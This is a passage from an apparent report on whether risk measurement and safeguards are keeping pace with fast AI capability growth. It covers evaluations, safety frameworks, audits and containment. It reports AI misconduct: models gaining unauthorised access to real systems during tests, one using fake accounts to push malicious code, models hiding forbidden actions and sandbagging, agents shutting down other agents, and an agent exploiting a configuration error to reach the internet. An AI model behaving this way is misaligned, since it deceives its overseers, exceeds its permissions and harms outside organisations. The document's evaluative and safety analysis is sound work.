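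Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that used to take Anthropic nearly two years would take one year.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding considerably.

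Unreleased models make a large difference to the picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, that reading no longer fits. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

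*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though they think other factors mattered in late 2025. They saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check that last finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

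The access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

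### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks after METR's data, covers research tasks that OpenAI staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

The agents' success rates varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users.

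A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours or a little less. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models, tasks and grading differ, but they suggest that time horizons are considerably shorter on tasks from a working laboratory than on tidy software tasks. Epoch's test suggests the same.

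The 46 percent also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent might complete, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement.

Experiments would give cleaner answers than company data, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) measured how much faster software developers work with AI than without it, but found that its data were missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users too. METR therefore considers its estimate of the speed-up a likely lower bound.

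### How faster research could widen the gap

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. That does not make research eight times as fast. A researcher who spends half the day programming and the other half waiting for experiments can at most double their output, even if AI makes programming instantaneous. Kwa (2026) put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models and concluded that each researcher's output had more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

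A one-off doubling in the speed of AI research would be much less worrying than an acceleration that sustains itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement in AI takes 12 months, and that each further improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because developers have already found the easy ideas. If each improvement makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19, so progress slows down. If each makes research twice as fast, the next takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. All later improvements would then happen within four years of the start, unless something else got in the way, such as a shortage of chips. In a note published by METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding of no bottleneck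 at Anthropic is some evidence that it could, but one year of faster progress is compatible with both of the invented cases.

When AI capabilities improve faster, the gap widens even if safety researchers work as fast as ever, because capabilities advance further in the time it takes to produce safeguards. Regulators and outside testers face the same problem, and they also start later because developers use new models internally before anyone outside can examine them.

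AI can also speed up safety research. If it did so by the same factor as capabilities research, the speedup would not widen the gap. Safety research may benefit less, though this is only an inference from the results above. Agents do best on work with a clear measure of success, such as raising a score, and much of safety research is about questions that lack one, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test would behave well elsewhere.

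In September OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, and at the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### Breaking into a network

The first premise is also about harm, which a general index does not measure. Hacking is a better test case because the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested successive models on breaking into simulated company networks.

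In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a much harder network. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

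The results appeared on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for the two newer models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
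| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Steady improvement could take a model from no successes to nothing but successes, which would look like a sudden leap in ability. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. If a chain has 30 steps and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the chain in about 4 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it completes the chain in about 74 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step. But for the same reason, developers and governments who watch a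 slowly rising average could get very little warning before a dangerous capability arrives.

Three conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. The institute switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

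The lack of defenders is probably the most important of the three. In a well-run company, security staff and automatic alarms watch for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose everything gained so far. A model that needs 15 hours and many experiments would have many chances to set one off. The safeguards matter less than they seem to, because they protect only until a comparable model without filters is available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the lag has since narrowed, although its data end in February 2026, before the recent jumps.

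A second set of tests, by the security company Irregular, shows less dramatic gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. The gains are large, but a skilled human attacker would still have an advantage on the hardest targets.

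The institute thinks AI models are getting better at hacking largely because they are getting better at programming and working independently in general. This strengthens the link between rising test scores and potential for harm, at least from hacking. But catastrophic risk has not necessarily doubled along with Anthropic's rate of progress. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even though METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

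Breaking into a company's network also falls far short of causing a million deaths. To kill that many people by hacking, attackers would have to disable services that very large numbers of people need to survive, such as electricity or water, in many places at once. They would also have to keep those services disabled while engineers worked to restore them, and Zero Energy had no engineers to do that.

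## Why tests may miss what AI systems can or will do

The Zero Energy test probably overstates what an AI model could do to a well-run company, because nobody was defending the network. Tests can also understate the danger, which matters more for the argument's second premise, that the means of measuring and containing harm are improving more slowly than capabilities. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's results in tests before release and its performance in the real world.

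Tests can miss how a model will behave as well as what it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so someone choosing between them by score would not have seen the difference.

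### Saturated tests and leaked answers

A test for a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the model fails it. If a model can't do a task that any dangerous model could do, its developer can argue that it is still below the danger level. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, and the test can't show whether the model is slightly or far above the test's level.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the risk that AI could automate AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

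Leaked answers also distort results. Benchmark questions circulate online, and developers train models on huge amounts of online text, so a model may have seen the answers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI checked for this by writing new arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models did markedly worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks directly because companies disclose little about their training data.

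Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which causes false alarms in tests for dangerous capabilities. In tests of behaviour, leaks cause false reassurance instead. A model that has read a published test scenario, and discussion of how it ought to respond, may behave well in that scenario and badly elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it chose to do. The figures come from the model's system card, the document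 in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. As a rough calculation, suppose that the tests find serious misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, and that the model behaved perfectly in the 43 percent where it recognised a test, but only because it recognised it. All the misbehaviour then came from the other 57 percent, so the true rate is about 1.8 percent, and an error of that size would change few decisions.

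But the calculation assumes the model would otherwise have behaved the same way in both groups. If models most easily recognise the scenarios that most tempt them to misbehave, the tests are least informative about the situations that matter most. The calculation also assumes the tools for reading internal activity catch every case.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do real damage that it thinks is fictional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

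While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or greater evaluation awareness explains the improvement. An improvement due to training should last outside tests, but one due to evaluation awareness may not.

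### Models that mislead their testers

A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but the greater worry is that it might hide what it can do. Researchers have seen models do worse in tests than in other contexts, a pattern called sandbagging. This evidence comes from experiments, so it shows that sandbagging is possible but not how often it happens. The frequency is hard to establish because a low score looks the same whether a model is holding back or can't do the task.

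One way to tell them apart is to read the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

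In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and a later step relies on the company's assessment of how well aligned they are. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, several steps of the argument become weaker at once, so nobody should treat these steps as independent layers of protection.

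### Long tasks and groups of agents

Grading a week's work takes much longer than grading a multiple-choice question. Measuring how long the work takes a person is also slow, and METR needs that information to calculate its time horizons. If three people each attempted 50 week-long tasks, they would work 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

METR updated its tests in November. The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

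*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long tasks take people. It accounted for people's failed attempts and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours could have a true horizon of about 5 to 28 hours. This is a problem for risk management because a safety threshold depends on the level a model has reached.

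Open-ended tasks also need human judges. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. AI is therefore not yet speeding up the invention of tests the way it speeds up programming.

Agents could also interact in ways that testing them separately would not reveal, and a group of ten agents has 45 pairs in which this could happen. The UN panel mentions new risks from such interactions but gives no example. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provides one, citing Anthropic's disclosure in its August risk report that agents had shut down other agents. Testing a single agent could not have found this behaviour because it requires at least two.

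### What developers let outsiders see

Even a perfect test would not fully inform the public if the developer chose which results to publish. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. METR's work on Anthropic shows how widely an outsider's view can vary within a few months:

| What METR reviewed in 2026 | What it worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
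|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit it |
| The risk report's section on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Veto or redact it |
| The acceleration of Anthropic's research (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

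In the review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and ten working days of access to the model. That is enough to notice if a model is far more capable than its developer says, but it leaves little time for tasks that take days and does not let METR check most of the scores.

For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

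METR had access to the private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. It disagreed with Anthropic, concluding that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Safety frameworks tie extra precautions to such thresholds, so the disagreement could affect which precautions a developer has to take.

The deeper access also had limits. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR says Anthropic's redactions leave readers depending on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories. If he is right,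 publishing those details would have widened the gap between capabilities and risk management.

### Showing that a capability is absent

A single success can show that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, testers have to argue that nobody could bring it out with better tools, more time or a different approach. After release, thousands of people try approaches that the testers never thought of.

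A model can pass every trial in a test and still misbehave at a rate too low for the test to detect. If it behaves well in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 percent of such trials. But if people used the model a million times a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 incidents daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without misbehavior, and even those would prove little if the model behaved differently outside tests.

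A report of "no dangerous capability found" also becomes less reassuring as models improve. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having some dangerous capability before testing, and the test would detect that capability nine times out of ten. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. For a more capable model that starts with a 50 percent chance, the same result leaves a 9 percent chance. If this model also sometimes recognises tests, so that the test would detect the capability only six times out of ten, the remaining chance is 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but a clean result becomes less reassuring whenever dangerous capabilities become more likely or tests become easier to recognise.

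In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence gathered after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. Evidence gathered after release is not available to someone deciding whether to release a model.

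### Attempts to measure better

Testers can largely solve the problem of leaked answers by replacing their questions regularly or generating new ones each time, but this does less about saturation. The Zero Energy network took five months' work, and two models had already beaten it by the time the first results came out. The AI Security Institute can still use it to compare how quickly and cheaply models break in, but it needs a harder network to find out what they can't do.

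Monitoring a model in use avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but rare incidents are hard to find among an enormous number of records. Anthropic's search for unauthorised access during its own tests illustrates this. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

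Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The August risk report disclosed that one of Anthropic's automated filters for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap. Even a monitor that works perfectly is of little use against irreversible harm if it detects it only afterwards.

Interpretability research might let testers examine a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. An AI model computes its answers by passing large sets of numbers through many layers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one tool, the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is using partway through its computation. The original averages measurements from many places in a text, and some are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version groups similar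 internal states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as preliminary work.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work. In December 2026, Lindsey explained that the team had shifted to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic now uses interpretability tools in some of the monitors it runs on its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Finding signs of deception inside a model is a reason for concern, but a tool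 that finds none may have missed them.

Outside evaluators with deep access have arguably made the most practical difference so far. Anthropic discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident because it was collecting transcripts for METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. But taking part was voluntary, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic".

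### Can safety margins make up for poor tests?

Imperfect tests are normal in engineering. An engineer who can't measure a bridge's strength exactly builds it to carry several times the expected load. AI developers could likewise act well before their tests show a danger. Several companies did this in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

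A developer could calculate the margin for a quantity like the time horizon. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals a little under six months of progress, so the developer could have its safeguards ready six months early. This would work only if the trend stayed steady, which it may not. Zero Energy went from defeating one OpenAI model every time to losing every time to the next.

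It is much harder to set a safety margin for how a model will behave, and nobody knows how to define one for a trait like honesty. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but computer scientists can't yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular kind of harmful behaviour.

Engineers also rely on a bridge behaving the same way during an inspection as at any other time. Regulators could not rely on this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Few regulators would set a safety margin large enough to cover an error that large. The European Union instead began to require measurements on ordinary roads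 as well as in the laboratory. Regulators can test a new car on the road before it goes on sale, but it is hard to observe how an AI model behaves in ordinary use until people are using it.

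## Whether developers' safeguards and safety practices keep up

Developers need safeguards to reduce the dangers that tests reveal. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a plan that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

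### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example of a developer's safety framework. For each danger it tracks, such as hacking, OpenAI sets capability thresholds called High and Critical and tests its models against them. It does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

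OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it concluded that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, required its strictest security for work on the model, and left many jobs paused until they met the new standard.

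But OpenAI had not worked out that standard in advance. Months earlier, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had noted that OpenAI described in detail how it would contain a High model, but not a Critical one. OpenAI was therefore still defining its security requirements in the weeks when it may already have needed them. It is now rewriting its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that most of the text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

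### Acceptable risk as a number

In nuclear power, regulators set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the operator has to show that its plant stays below it. As an invented example, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing all power to the cooling pumps. The plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 200,000 a year, and the plant passes. But if a flood knocks out both generators in one of every 1,000 power cuts, the risk rises to about 1 in 18,000 and the plant fails. A tsunami did flood backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

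This kind of calculation is called risk modelling. It combines a scenario, meaning the steps from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that all of them use fixed requirements alongside such estimates. For example, a reactor has to withstand a break in its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely that is. AI developers can't easily guarantee that a model will meet such a requirement, because they train their models on data and have no blueprint of how the finished model works.

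Most published estimates of AI risk cover only capabilities, which are one input to a risk model. Knowing that an AI model can break into a test network is not enough to work out how many people would use it against a hospital, or how often they would succeed.

The frameworks also set no limit to compare a risk estimate with. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. None of the twelve companies says how likely such an event may become before the company has to stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants proof that the annual risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million, which he describes as the standard for nuclear reactors (quoted in Cumming,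 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

A numerical risk estimate might not mean much yet, because nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes and a developer could meet Russell's demand with a guess. Nuclear power was not much better off at first. The first full study of this kind, the US government's Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975, almost two decades after the country's first commercial plant opened. Risk modelling can still be useful when the total is unreliable, because the people doing it have to look for single events that would defeat several safeguards at once, such as the flood that would disable both generators.

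### An audit of twelve frameworks

The most detailed audit of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in high-risk industries. A company got 0 percent if its framework did not mention a practice and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

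| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors have already promised. Companies could improve most in governance, probably because they can borrow risk committees and audits from banks and airlines, whereas analysing AI risks may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

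Within risk reduction, the twelve companies scored lowest on protection against loss of control, with a median of 6 percent. Anthropic, for example, promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so. No company set a clear numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a filter. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

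The audit covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card or system card, although its framework promised to share test results. A company can also earn a good score for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. Rankings depend heavily on what the auditors count. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in this audit, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

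### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has graded AI companies in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Outside experts grade each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They rely mainly on public documents and a survey the institute sends to the companies.

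In the summer 2025 edition, the panel found that none of the seven companies it covered had a robust strategy for keeping control of the systems they were building. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that OpenAI moved up partly by publishing a whistleblowing policy and giving the institute more information. The winter edition added an eighth company and found a growing divide separating Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind from the other five.

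Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was again the weakest area. The reviewers gave the companies credit for interpretability research and for monitoring their models' reasoning, but judged these measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

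The institute is not neutral, having launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios notes that its panel consists of researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel less worried about advanced AI might have given existential safety less weight. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. Hardin also makes allowances for Chinese companies, which have less reason to publish voluntary safety policies because China already regulates advanced AI by law.

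Reviewers grade a company against their idea of good practice, but the gap depends on what the company's own models require, so even a fair grade would not measure it. If a company kept a C for two years while its models went from handling tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several days, its safeguards would probably have fallen further behind. An F for Mistral may also matter less than a C for OpenAI if OpenAI's models can do much more harm.

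Publishing a whistleblowing policy raises a company's grade and may help outsiders learn about problems, but it does not keep a model under control. Editions of the index are hard to compare because the institute has changed which companies it grades and how many indicators it uses. The index and the SaferAI audit are also not fully separate evidence, since the summer 2025 index used SaferAI's grades for the frameworks.

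### Weaker promises

Anthropic used to promise to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, though it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained why. The reviewers for the 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts".

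The usual defence of such changes is that a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors with weaker safeguards without making the world safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a version of this argument about fixed thresholds. But several companies now judge their own risk by comparison with others. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets it justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If every company did this, one company's lower standards could give all the others a reason to lower theirs.

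Some changes also make a framework harder to check. DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research as progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, such as twice as fast. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. An outsider could have compared a similar estimate for DeepMind with the old threshold. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company published a clear justification.

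Regulation may have contributed to the vagueness, though this is a guess. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. That makes their promises more credible, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague words like "may". The European Union limits this problem for developers that use its code of practice to show they comply with the law, because the code specifies what a framework must contain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that explains how its practices meet the California and EU requirements.

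### OpenAI's pauses

Written commitments have been a poor guide to what companies do. By 18 August, soon after the index criticised OpenAI for weakening its commitments, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic, which had the index's best grade, said in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November, however, it delayed training its next model.

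A voluntary pause protects people less than a reliable promise to pause would, because nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company will pause next time, especially if a competitor is close behind.

The pauses were also short, lasting about three and a half weeks in total. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 13 percent in that period. The pauses were useful mainly because they gave engineers time to fix particular weaknesses.

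### Containing models during training

In November, OpenAI described the system it had built in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the document. A model goes through three stages, and it has to pass a safety review before each move to the next:

- During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access. It relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
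- During internal use, employees work with the model outside containment, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and on monitoring.
- After public release, it adds investigations of suspicious users, who may be trying to make the model do harm.

OpenAI's reaction times are among the few published figures on how its safeguards are changing. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reports that the company took several days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI now has a central control system that stops a model's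 output within 35 seconds of an order.

In the September case, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent, although a person had begun investigating within minutes. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If the September alert belonged to that category, they missed the target by two hours. A faster way to stop an agent does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it, so OpenAI has also made the stop automatic when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

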